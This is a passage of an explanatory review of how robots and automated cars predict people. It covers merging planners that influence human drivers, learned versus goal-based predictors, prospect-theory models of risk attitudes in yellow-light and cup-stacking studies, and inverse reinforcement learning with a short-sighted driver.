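Real steering and braking vary continuously, so the software can't list every option. It starts with one plan and improves it in small steps, which means it needs to know how the driver's response changes when the plan does. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that sets out the method in full, derives this from the fact that a driver who is already responding in the best way cannot gain from a small adjustment. The derivative of R_H with respect to u_H is therefore zero. Differentiating that condition gives

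$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H \, \partial u_R}$$

The last factor measures how much the car's plan changes what the driver gains from an action such as braking a little harder. If the driver doesn't care about the car, this factor is zero and the car has no influence. The car carries out the first step of the best plan it finds, observes what the driver does, and plans again.

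The method assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do. Sadigh justifies this on the grounds that the plan covers such a short time that a driver can guess the rest of it. The calculation is also slow. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) found that planning this way took about four times as long as with a naive forecast.

### Learning the driver's reward

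The software learns the driver's reward from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers first choose the features that a driver might care about. Sadigh used distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and distance from the other car. The reward is a weighted sum of these, and the software looks for the weights w that make the recorded driving most probable under

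$$P(u_H \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H))}{\int \exp(R_H(x, u_R, \tilde{u}_H)) \, d\tilde{u}_H}$$

This is the noisily rational model applied to whole stretches of driving instead of single choices. The weights absorb the rationality coefficient β. One person provided the demonstrations by driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed preset routes.

The planner learns the weights from a model in which drivers make random errors, but it plans a merge using only the driver's single best response, as in a rational-choice model. Sadigh lists planning with a range of possible responses as a next step.

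Ten people tested the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Sadigh added a term to the car's reward for a particular effect on the human driver, without specifying how the car should produce it. To slow people down, the car merged in front of them. To make them change lanes, it straddled two lanes, and to make them go first at an intersection, it backed up slightly. All three effects were statistically significant, although people did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The experiment can't show how often drivers on a real road would fail to respond, because it tested only ten people, who were in no physical danger.

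### Learning to merge with and without a model of the driver

Swamy and colleagues used a simulated merge to measure how much a car gains from assuming that a human driver pursues a goal. The car is in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead of it in the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left. A simulated human driver starts behind it in the middle or left lane. The car gets the highest reward by merging in front of the human, who then makes room. It loses time if it lets the human pass first.

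The simulated human wants to make progress, stay in lane and on the road, keep away from the other car, and avoid sharp manoeuvres. At every step, the human sees the car's plan and works out the best response over the next five steps. The goal-based model makes the same assumptions, so it only has to learn how much weight the human gives each goal. The learned predictor, which Swamy and colleagues call a black box, is a neural network that forecasts the human's movements from both vehicles' recent movements and the car's plan. Swamy and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with no model of the human, in which the car learns by trial and error what earns reward.

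| Method | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based model | Human reacting to a car that drives nearby at constant speed | Merged in front from the start, and improved with data |
| Learned predictor | The same | Kept letting the human pass |
| Learned predictor | The car's own encounters with the human | Kept letting the human pass |
| Learned predictor | The car's own encounters, plus examples of ideal merges | Caught up with the goal-based model using about ten times as much data |
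| No human model | Trial and error | Did far worse with several orders of magnitude more data |

Before the test, the goal-based model and the learned predictors all trained on records of the human driving alone. Their forecasts of the human's path were very similar, but they differed on how that path would change if the car merged. A network trained only on such records forecasts that the human will keep going whatever the car does, so the planner lets the human pass. The goal-based model assumes that the human wants to avoid collisions, so it forecasts that the human will slow down for a merging car, even though the records contain no such case.

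Data from a car driving at constant speed didn't correct the learned predictor, because they showed only mild reactions, and the network could not extrapolate from a driver who eases off slightly to one who makes room for a merge. Data from the car's own driving didn't correct it either, and collecting more would not have helped. The predictor forecast that the human would not make room, so the car never tried to merge in front and never recorded a human making room.

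The ideal merges solved the problem, but they came from a car that planned with the true model of the human, which no engineer has. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of each other could sometimes replace them. The paper is also inconsistent about how well this predictor did. According to the text, it matched the goal-based model, but according to a figure caption, it still waited, on average, for the human to pass.

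The test favoured the goal-based model because its assumptions about the simulated human were all correct and its initial training had already brought it close to the answer. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it might have got stuck too if it had started from a different point and the data had contained no reactions.

### Drivers who break the model's assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated human in eight ways. In one test they took models trained on the original human and used them on the altered ones without retraining. They describe the results for seven:

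| Altered driver | What changed | Result without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spots | Cannot see cars outside a limited field of view | Goal-based model did better |
| Short planning horizon | Plans only one step ahead | Goal-based model did well; learned predictor did poorly |
| Weaker controls | Half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Same as for the short horizon |
| Panic | Weaker controls, and stops at once if a car is less than two lengths behind | Same as for the short horizon |
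| Easily alarmed | Swerves out of the lane if the car angles slightly towards it | Both did about as well as before |
| Guards blind spots | Dislikes having a car there | Both did about as well as before |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the car | Goal-based model did better |

The eighth driver minds cars ahead and behind more than cars alongside.

Three of the changes made the goal-based model's task easier, so it may be less robust than it looks here. Drivers with short horizons, weak controls or a tendency to panic all drive more slowly, which leaves more room to merge. The car earned even more reward with them than with the original human. The learned predictor did badly because these drivers' movements were unlike anything in its training data.

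In the other test, the models could learn from each altered driver. The goal-based model did better at first with all of them. With enough data, the learned predictor matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

### A wrong forecast that improved the merge

That last result is odd because a learned predictor, unlike a false assumption, should improve with more data. Swamy and colleagues traced the result to the planner, which looks only a few steps ahead.

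Suppose, again with invented numbers, that merging in front of the aggressive driver loses the car 1 point within those few steps, because the two vehicles come uncomfortably close, but gains it 5 points later from the open lane. Waiting is worth 0. With an accurate forecast, the planner counts only the loss of 1 point, so the car waits. The goal-based model wrongly forecasts that the driver will slow down a lot, which makes merging appear worth +1, so the car merges and finishes 4 points ahead. A planner that looked further ahead would have merged with the accurate forecast too, so this is a reason to improve the planner rather than keep the wrong forecast.

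Swamy and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in other settings, where the two errors might add up instead of cancelling out. They expect learned predictors to perform best on average when given enough of the right data. The choice of task also matters. In an earlier version of the study, the car came up behind a human driver to get them to move aside. Almost any forecast led to the right plan, because even most of the wrong ones predicted that the driver would move.

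The plans were better only in that the car earned more reward under the researchers' definition, which didn't count the aggressive driver's reward.

### Real lane changes

All of those drivers were simulated. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a goal-based model against data from real drivers. They rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later version of the 2016 work, and fitted it to 5,581 lane changes filmed by drones on German motorways. The fitting failed for 41%. They then simulated each of the remaining 3,279 drivers in the situation used to fit it, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding vehicles would move. Only 40.2% changed lanes as the real driver had, while 26.7% collided with another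 vehicle, 15.0% left the road, and the rest stayed in lane.

Many of the collisions happened because the model represents a driver's wish to avoid them as a penalty that depends only on distance. When a real driver moves into a gap close to another car, the software estimates that this person has little aversion to collisions. The simulated driver then stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle in front. In the Swamy study, the researchers built the simulated human to judge danger by distance, as the model assumes.

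Siebinga and colleagues left out lane changes to the right. German drivers must use the right-hand lane when it is free, but the model's reward did not include traffic law, so the model could not explain these moves.

The test was harsh in some respects. The simulated drivers planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, too little to see the benefit of overtaking, and each learned from a single lane change. A longer horizon might have helped, but Siebinga and colleagues expect any model with a similar distance penalty to have the same problem. They did not test how these errors would affect a car that relied on the forecasts.

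### Who pays if the driver does not brake

Suppose an automated car merges at 90 km/h, 20 metres ahead of a driver doing 108 km/h. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, braking at a gentle 1 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. After 3 seconds it takes 2.5 m/s², and after 3.5 seconds 5 m/s², which is hard braking. A driver who looks at a phone for 4 seconds hits the car. Braking is in this driver's interest, as the planner assumes, but a distracted person can't brake in time.

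In the earlier example, where merging was worth 5 points if the driver braked and −100 if not, the car should merge only if the chance of the driver not braking is below about 2.9%. The planner treats that chance as zero. If the designers also counted the driver's points, with the same weight as the car's, the limit would fall to about 1.3%.

Unless the car's designers give weight to the other driver's losses, those losses count only if they also affect the car. Even when the merge succeeds, the driver has to brake for somebody else's benefit. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) notes that this kind of planning can implicitly "manipulate" the other driver. It also limits each car to considering its influence on one human driver at a time, because the planning takes so much computation. The calculation therefore leaves out the person behind the driver who brakes,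 who may have to brake even harder. The Swamy simulation had no traffic behind the human, so a driver who panicked and stopped completely was only a benefit to the car.

The main argument for such merges is that people make them too. Drivers joining a busy road rely on others to ease off, and a car that never does this may wait a very long time or stop where nobody expects it. This seems to justify merging in front of someone who only has to lift off the accelerator. Merging is much harder to justify when the other driver must brake promptly to prevent a collision, since that person hasn't agreed to the risk and may not have noticed the car.

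Designers can reduce the burden on the other driver by changing the car's reward. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) mentions a penalty for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) treats the original method as a "selfish baseline", which in its merging task is equivalent to counting only the car's reward.

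The car can also check whether the driver is paying attention. Sadigh's dissertation describes a planner that makes the car nudge towards the next lane or brake slightly to see how the driver reacts. This method identified distracted drivers more accurately than passive observation. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that gives up the merge if it senses that the driver is distracted. The nudge exposes the driver to a small risk, though, and a driver who was attentive a moment ago can still look away.

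Small errors in the learned reward can cause a collision. In a dissertation, Sadigh searched for the most harmful thing a driver could do while roughly following that reward. The car's plan became unsafe at an intersection once the reward was wrong by 0.025, and in a lane change once it was wrong by 0.11. Sadigh estimated the likely error at about 0.1 by asking a person to choose between pairs of manoeuvres 100 times. An error of that size would make the intersection plan unsafe but leave the lane change narrowly safe.

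A stronger safeguard is to ensure that the car never depends on the other driver's help to avoid a collision. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, built a controller that always keeps a collision-free escape manoeuvre available, whatever the other car does. They tested it on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with another car beside it. The car can still start a merge that requires the other driver to make room, but it must be able to back out. It will probably give up some merges that would have worked.

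### Learned predictors and hybrids in 2026

Learned predictors have become much more common since these studies. Rahmani and colleagues report that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are now widespread in traffic simulation, and that companies increasingly use them in automated vehicles on the road. Some newer models forecast several road users together, which suits a merge better than forecasting each one separately.

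The problem that caused the learned predictors in the Swamy study to fail still matters, because the records may not show how a driver would respond if the car pulled in. Rahmani and colleagues list forecasts of such responses among the needs that earlier surveys had not fully addressed. Testing is also difficult because popular simulators typically control other vehicles with simple rules or replay their recorded movements, and replayed vehicles can't react to a car that wasn't in the recording.

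Companies with large fleets have an advantage over the simulated car because their records include many human drivers making room for others. But people tend to merge in front of drivers who look likely to let them in, such as those who have slowed slightly. A predictor that doesn't account for such signs may overestimate how often drivers yield in general.

Learned predictors do poorly on rare events partly because behaviour cloning trains them to minimise average error. Mispredicting the one driver in 10,000 who speeds up to block a merge barely raises that average. Researchers can generate artificial examples of dangerous situations to make up for the shortage of real ones, but they then have to assume how the people in them behave.

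Hybrids combine learned predictors with assumptions about people. Swamy and colleagues suggested relying on assumed goals while data are scarce and giving the model more freedom as data accumulate. Rahmani and colleagues describe a family of methods that build theories of attention, risk perception and decision-making, or the physics of vehicles, into neural networks. Such a theory can fill gaps in the records, such as by predicting that people will brake to avoid a collision in a situation no one has filmed. But it will be wrong about the rare driver who speeds up instead, and there may be too few records of such drivers to correct it.

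## A yellow light, a cup tower and models of attitudes to risk

The simulated drivers in the merging studies could see the automated car's plan, so they knew the outcome of each response. People often have to act without knowing the outcome, and they misjudge the odds in fairly consistent ways. Kwon and colleagues gave a robot a model of those misjudgements and compared it with the noisily rational model, which can never assign the worse of two options a probability above 50%.

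Their model keeps the noisily rational formula but replaces each action's true expected value with the value the person feels it has. It can therefore predict that someone will probably choose the worse option if that option feels better. The felt values come from the cumulative version of prospect theory that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992.

### How prospect theory distorts rewards and odds

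The theory treats every result as a gain or loss R from some starting point, and converts it into a felt value:

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha_+} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{\alpha_-} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponents α₊ (for gains) and α₋ (for losses) lie between 0 and 1. The lower they are, the less each additional dollar matters. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for both was 0.88, so doubling a prize multiplies its felt value by 1.84. The parameter λ measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases, and their median estimate for it was 2.25.

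A second function distorts the probabilities:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

At γ = 1, people weigh probabilities correctly. At lower values, they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Gains and losses have separate values of γ, and the 1992 medians were 0.61 and 0.69 respectively. At 0.61, people treat a 5% chance of a prize as 13%, a 20% chance as 26%, and a 95% chance as 79%.

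If there are several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst. The weight π of each one is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to one, and then compute

$$V_{PT}(a) = \sum_i \pi_i \, v(R_i)$$

which takes the place of V(a) in the noisily rational formula. Including the rationality coefficient β, the model has six adjustable numbers, and the noisily rational model has one. Setting the other five to 1 turns prospect theory back into the noisily rational model.

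### Drivers who stop too often

Kwon and colleagues open their paper with a self-driving car waiting to turn left. A driver coming the other way has a yellow light and a 95% chance of getting through before it turns red. Kwon and colleagues suppose stopping is still the rational choice, because running the red light could mean a ticket or a crash. A car that relies on the noisily rational model therefore predicts that the driver will stop, and turns left. If the driver takes the chance, the two cars may collide.

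The researchers surveyed 30 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and incur a different fee. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Participants had either eight seconds or unlimited time to answer. Some questions gave the exact chance, some reported what had happened to earlier cars (19 out of 380 had met a red light), and some mentioned only "some probability".

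The expected cost of the ticket is $25 at a 5% chance of red and $475 at 95%. According to the paper, accelerating was better in the 5% case and stopping was better in the 95% case, so if only money counted, the late fee must have been between those two amounts. In every condition, more people chose to stop than to accelerate. Their bias at the 5% light was therefore too much caution, the opposite of the recklessness in the opening example.

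The reckless driver appeared only in a simulation. The researchers set the chance of a red light to 95%, varied how often the driver accelerated, and fitted both models to the results. Prospect theory could match a driver who usually accelerated, but the noisily rational model could not. This shows which behaviour each model can reproduce, but it isn't evidence that real drivers behave this way.

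Prospect theory can explain some excess caution at the 5% light. With the 1992 medians, a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%, and a person would pay up to $41, instead of $25, to avoid the risk of the ticket. The theory therefore predicts stopping if the late fee was, say, $35, but explaining a stop when the fee was $200 would require much larger distortions.

Stopping may also not have been a mistake. People may want to obey the law or avoid hitting someone, and a $500 ticket doesn't capture either goal. If so, they were acting on goals the researchers left out, and the rule-following assumption would have predicted their choice without any theory of bias. Participants who were told only of "some probability" couldn't tell a 5% light from a 95% one, so stopping at the 5% light can hardly count as an error.

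The improved forecast might not change what the car waiting to turn left does. At the 5% light, the chance that the other driver accelerates is at least 50% under the noisily rational model, so the car waits. If prospect theory correctly lowered that chance to 20%, a car limited to a 1% risk of collision would still have to wait. A survey of 30 people could not justify turning under that limit, because even if all of them had said they would stop, the true share who accelerate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

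### Twenty points for certain

The researchers also tested the model on a robot arm that helped people stack five cups into a tower. The person could aim for a stable tower, which took more effort but never fell and earned 20 points, or an unstable one, which earned 105 points if it stood but nothing if it collapsed, as it did 80% of the time. The unstable tower has an expected value of 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, so the stable one earns one point less on average.

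Choosing certainty gives up only one point per tower on average, whereas the result of one unstable tower typically varies by about 42 points around its average. Someone would have to build nearly 1,800 unstable towers before their expected advantage was as large as the typical effect of luck on the total.

In an online study, 50 people learned the rewards and watched five videos of each tower. The stable tower stayed up in all five of its videos, and the unstable one in one of five. Most participants then chose the stable tower. The figure was 84% in preliminary studies, according to the researchers' blog post for the Stanford AI Lab.

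Ten people then built towers with the arm in a laboratory. Each had ten practice rounds, five with a robot that used the noisily rational model and five with one that used prospect theory. They then did one recorded round with each robot. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials, but the noisily rational robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for a cup the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues use that distance as a measure of safety, since the arm had to take longer routes after it got in someone's way.

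Participants rated the prospect-theory robot as more efficient. Their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance, and the robots did not differ significantly in how enjoyable or understanding they seemed. One participant complained that the noisily rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". The robot's bad forecast affected the human partner, mostly by wasting their time.

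This is good evidence that predicting the right tower helps, though it comes from only ten people, six of whom had worked with the robot before. It is much weaker evidence for prospect theory. A robot programmed to assume that people build the stable tower would have made the same prediction, and so would a learned predictor that had counted the choices in the online study. The noisily rational robot might also have done better with a more careful plan. With options one point apart and β = 0.1, for instance, the model gives the unstable tower a probability of only 52%, which gives the robot little reason to reach for a cup before seeing where the person's hand is going.

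In both tasks, people showed the bias when the options were close in value. When Kwon and colleagues gave the drivers choices with one clearly better option, people picked it in 93% of trials. A model of attitudes to risk therefore improves predictions most where a wrong choice makes little difference to the person. The consequences for the robot are separate, though, because a person who gives up only one point may still collide with an arm whose movements were planned for the other tower.

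### The standard parameters predict the wrong tower

With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the theory wrongly predicts that people will gamble on the unstable tower. The felt value of 20 certain points is 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0. A 20% chance of 105 points is weighted as 26%, so the felt value of the unstable tower is 0.261 × 105^0.88 ≈ 15.7. For any β above zero, the predicted probability of choosing the stable tower, which people actually preferred, is therefore below 50%.

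This follows from a well-known feature of the theory. Inflating small probabilities makes people cautious about unlikely losses, which is why they buy insurance, but also keen on unlikely gains, which is why they buy lottery tickets. A driver at the yellow light faces an unlikely loss, while someone building the unstable tower has a small chance of a gain.

Small changes to the parameters reverse the forecast. If γ stays at 0.61, lowering α₊ from 0.88 to 0.80 is enough to reverse it. If α₊ stays at 0.88 and people weigh the 20% chance correctly, the unstable tower is worth 12.0 and the model predicts that they will choose the stable one.

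Published estimates vary by far more than that. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, sets out plausible ranges for the parameters, centred on a meta-analysis of 812 estimates from 166 papers, and also lists values for participants in Zurich and Beijing. These use another common weighting function, with an extra number δ that raises or lowers the whole curve:

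$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Putting each set of values into the tower choice gives these results, which are comparable only within a row:

| Source of the parameters | Stable tower | Unstable tower | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 medians | 14.0 | 15.7 | Unstable |
| 1992 value function, undistorted odds | 14.0 | 12.0 | Stable |
| Centre of Einsiedler's ranges | 8.1 | 7.2 | Stable |
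| Zurich 2006, larger group | 14.8 | 21.2 | Unstable |
| Beijing 2005, larger group | 3.1 | 2.9 | Stable |

The "larger group" in each city is the roughly four fifths of participants who distorted probabilities. The remaining fifth weighed them almost correctly. An engineer who took prospect theory from the literature could therefore justify either forecast. Even the forecast from the centre of Einsiedler's ranges would reverse if α₊ rose from 0.70 to 0.78, and the ranges allow for larger differences than that.

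Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the parameters to their own participants' choices. This makes sense because psychologists have found that people tend to give rare events too much weight when the odds are described to them, but less weight when they learn the odds from experience. The 1992 estimates came from described gambles, whereas the tower builders learned from videos or from watching their own towers fall. Anyone who built the unstable tower five times in practice had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) also found a large gap between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience in conversational language models, but not in models trained to reason.

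Experience may explain why the builders didn't find a 20% chance attractive, but the studies didn't test this. A simpler explanation fits equally well. If people weigh the odds correctly but care slightly less about each extra point, any α₊ below 0.97 makes the stable tower the better choice. Economists call this risk aversion and consider it rational. Choosing the stable tower is a mistake only if people's goal is to maximise their average points.

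### Fitting and scoring on the same choices

In the yellow-light and online tower studies, Kwon and colleagues fitted the noisily rational and prospect theory models to people's choices and then scored them on the same choices. Prospect theory includes the noisily rational model as a special case, so if both models have their best settings, it will fit at least as well, and the comparison can only show how much better it fits.

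They measured the fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the real ones exactly and grows as they differ more. They reported its logarithm, so lower scores are better. In the driving survey, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. Prospect theory's whole advantage came from the 5% light, since the models did not differ significantly at the 95% light.

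In the online tower study, the prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model scored −1.3. If 84% of people choose the stable tower, forecasting a coin toss scores about −1.4 (using natural logarithms), so the noisily rational model did roughly as well as the 50% limit allows. A score of −8.7 means that the prospect-theory forecast was within one percentage point of the real share, which is less than the two points that one participant out of 50 represents. Such a close match is unsurprising, because three parameters (α₊, γ₊ and β) were free to fit a single percentage.

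The significance tests for these two studies are also hard to interpret. The fitting program drew 30 sets of parameter values for each model, and the tests appear to treat every draw as a separate observation. The test for the online tower study has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches 30 draws but not the study's 50 participants. Drawing 300 sets could have made the result look much more significant without any new data from participants. The tests of completion time and distance in the laboratory don't have this problem, because they compare the ten participants.

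Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could overfit prospect theory when data are scarce, but note that both models learned from the same amount of data. An appendix to their paper reports a better test. Seventeen people each played two maze games under a two-minute limit. Each game had a 95% chance of using one set of rewards and a 5% chance of using another. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one maze and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. Prospect theory predicted those moves significantly better than the other model did.

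The choices in the mazes were also closer to the standard theory. Twelve of the 17 players tried for a 5% chance of 25 points when they could have had 2 for certain, giving up an expected 0.75 points. The 1992 medians predict this, because they give the gamble a felt value of 2.2 and the certain points 1.8. In another choice, 15 players avoided a 5% chance of losing 10 points, although the risky route was worth slightly more on average. The players knew the 5% from the rules of the game, and the 1992 estimates also came from choices where people were told the probabilities. The test shows that a person's attitude to risk can carry over between two similar games, but it doesn't show whether that attitude would carry over from a maze to a road.

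### How much prospect theory can fit

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a way to tell whether a model fits well because it is right or because it could fit almost anything. They combine two measures. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the naive rule} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

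The lowest possible error isn't zero, because people give different answers to the same question and a single forecast can't match them all.

To measure restrictiveness, a program generates random sets of answers that follow basic rules, such as that people prefer a higher chance of the larger prize. It then fits the model to each set and divides the model's error by the naive rule's error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It ranges from 0, for a model that can fit any generated set perfectly, to 1, for a model that never improves on the naive rule.

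Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to 25 gambles for Swiss francs, for which participants had named the certain amount they considered equally good. As *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes, the participants were 179 students in Zurich. The naive rule assumed that everyone values a gamble at its expected value. The table compares versions of prospect theory with different parameters left free, where α₊ sets the shape of the value function, γ the curvature of the probability weights and δ their height:

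| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α₊, γ and δ | 95% | 0.29 |
| α₊ and γ | 84% | 0.43 |
| γ and δ | 91% | 0.49 |
| α₊ | 18% | 0.81 |

The full version captures nearly everything predictable in the students' answers, but it also captures 71% of the possible improvement when the answers are randomly generated, so part of its success comes from flexibility. It still fits real answers clearly better than random ones, so it does describe something about people. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that it adds some structure beyond the basic rules, but not very much.

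The cup tower is a far easier test than this, because a model that can fit most random patterns across 25 gambles can easily fit one percentage from one choice.

Ordinary risk aversion, with only α₊ free, is enough to explain the tower choice, but the table shows that it explains just 18% of what is predictable across the 25 gambles. Distorted probabilities, set by γ and δ, account for most of it. Adding α₊ to γ and δ raises completeness by four percentage points but makes the model much more flexible, so a robot with little data may predict better without it. Similarly, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) report in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* that a two-parameter version came close in completeness to procedures built on large language models and to neural networks trained for tables of data, while ruling out many more patterns.

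A robot that meets a stranger can't fit parameters beforehand and has to take them from the literature. Einsiedler measured how much accuracy this loses, using the same gambles but a cruder naive rule that always guesses midway between the two prizes. With fitted parameters, prospect theory was 97% complete. With parameters drawn from the ranges in the literature, it averaged 64%, and with parameters drawn evenly from all the values the theory allows, it did worse than the naive rule. A model with no parameters to fit, which assumes that people value a gamble at its expected value, was 49% complete.

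Prospect theory with published parameters therefore predicts choices in these gambles better than the rational assumption does, but by much less than the fitted results suggest. The comparison may slightly overstate its advantage, because the meta-analysis included the experiment that supplied the gambles. Einsiedler also found the published parameters less suitable for losses than for gains, which matters for yellow lights and most other driving decisions.

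### Learning a partner's attitude to risk

A robot can also estimate the parameters as it works with someone, instead of fixing them in advance. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built an agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk and adapts to it. In simulations, teams with this agent performed better than teams whose agent assumed a rational partner, and its choices respected the partner's preferences more closely. However, the simulated partners followed prospect theory themselves, so the agent made the right kind of assumptions about them, as the goal-based model did in the merging study by Swamy and colleagues.

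Smith and Zhang outline how they simulate such partners in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The simulated partner learns by trial and error, keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of how well things will go after action a in situation s. It updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + k\left[\rho(\tau) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

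where k sets the speed of learning. The list τ contains every possible result of the action with its probability, and counts both the immediate reward and the value of the situation that follows. Ordinary learning would replace ρ(τ) with the average of the list. Smith and Zhang use its prospect-theory value, so the simulated partner comes to act as a person with those distortions would. By varying the parameters, they can train a robot for many kinds of partner without collecting human data first.

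The same paper reports what happened when the robot was wrong about real people. The analysis covered 38 participants, who each played seven games in which they and the robot had to pursue something together at some risk. The robot had trained for either cautious or risk-seeking partners, and the researchers paired it with people who either fitted that training or didn't. Mismatched teams earned less reward, completed fewer tasks and took longer. The robot also pulled the team away from the person's preferences, so cautious people ended up in teams that took more risks. Participants trusted the mismatched robot less, and their trust declined over time.

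The researchers couldn't know each participant's natural attitude to risk, so they tried to create one. They told some people that a large penalty was likely, to make them cautious, and others that a small penalty was unlikely, to make them bold. They excluded eight people who did not respond as intended. But a perfectly rational person would also be more careful after hearing that a large penalty was likely. The experiment therefore shows the harm of misjudging what a partner believes about the danger, and a noisily rational model that correctly included those beliefs might have predicted the same behaviour. The experiment also compared a correct model of the partner only with an incorrect one, so it can't show whether a robot that assumes the wrong bias does worse than one that assumes no bias.

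## Inferring what a short-sighted driver wants

Prospect theory changes how a forecast derives a person's action from their goal. Many predictors also infer the goal from the person's past actions, then use it to forecast later ones. If a predictor treats a person's error as a preference, its forecasts can also be wrong in new situations.

Sadigh used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a driver's reward from demonstrations. For each goal the person might have, the software computes, usually with the noisily rational model, how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the person did. It then multiplies that likelihood by how probable the goal seemed beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to one. To predict what the person will do in a new situation, it computes what someone with the inferred goal would do.

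*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method's success in predicting paths for self-driving vehicles on roads they had not seen.

### Three seconds of foresight

A driver is stuck behind a slow lorry, with a free lane beside her. Pulling out loses her 3 points for the effort and brings no benefit for the first 2 seconds (all the numbers here are invented). After that she gains 1 point a second if she wants to go fast, and nothing if she doesn't mind going slowly. She does want to go fast, but she only thinks about the next 3 seconds. Over that time overtaking is worth 1 − 3 = −2 points, so she stays behind the lorry.

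The software is set up to assume that she looks 10 seconds ahead. Over 10 seconds, overtaking is worth 8 − 3 = 5 points to someone who wants to go fast, and −3 to someone who doesn't mind going slowly. With a rationality coefficient β of 5, a driver who wants to go fast would stay behind the lorry about once in 72 billion times. Even if the software starts with equal probabilities for the two goals, after she stays behind it assigns a probability of almost 1 to her not minding going slowly.

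Then the lorry turns off. An automated car is waiting in a side road ahead and can pull out safely only if she keeps to her present speed. Speeding up now has a 1-point penalty and an immediate benefit. The software models her as a driver who doesn't mind going slowly, for whom speeding up is worth −1 point, so it forecasts a 0.7% chance that she accelerates. That is within the 1% risk limit, so the car pulls out. But over the 3 seconds that she considers, speeding up is worth 3 − 1 = 2 points to her, so she is almost certain to do it.

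Software that assumed the right horizon would have inferred almost nothing about what she wanted from watching her behind the lorry, because a driver who looks 3 seconds ahead stays there whatever she wants. It would have estimated a chance of about 50% that she would accelerate, and the car would have waited.

The mistaken software is also slow to recover. Each time she accelerates on a clear road, the odds shift towards the right goal by a factor of about 150, so it takes five of these occasions to make the two goals equally likely again. More recordings of her behind lorries would shift the odds further towards the wrong goal.

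### Simulated people with known biases

Nobody can look up a real person's goal to check whether software has inferred it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose goals and biases they had chosen themselves. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s, a, s') + d \, V(s')\right]$$

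The person picks the action a with the best average result, counting both the immediate reward r and the value of the situation s′ that follows. The discount factor d, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Changing one part of the equation at a time produced eight kinds of bias:

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Random errors, as in the noisily rational model |
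| Probabilities P | Misjudging one's control over events; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Losses weigh differently from gains, and large amounts count for less |
| Adding up rewards | Only the best moment counts |
| Weight on the future | Three forms of short-sightedness |

The simulated people then acted in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had ten situations, two actions in each situation, and 64 possible combinations of rewards. The software calculated the probability of each combination from up to 30 steps of behaviour. Chan and colleagues scored the software by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true combination, so lower scores are better.

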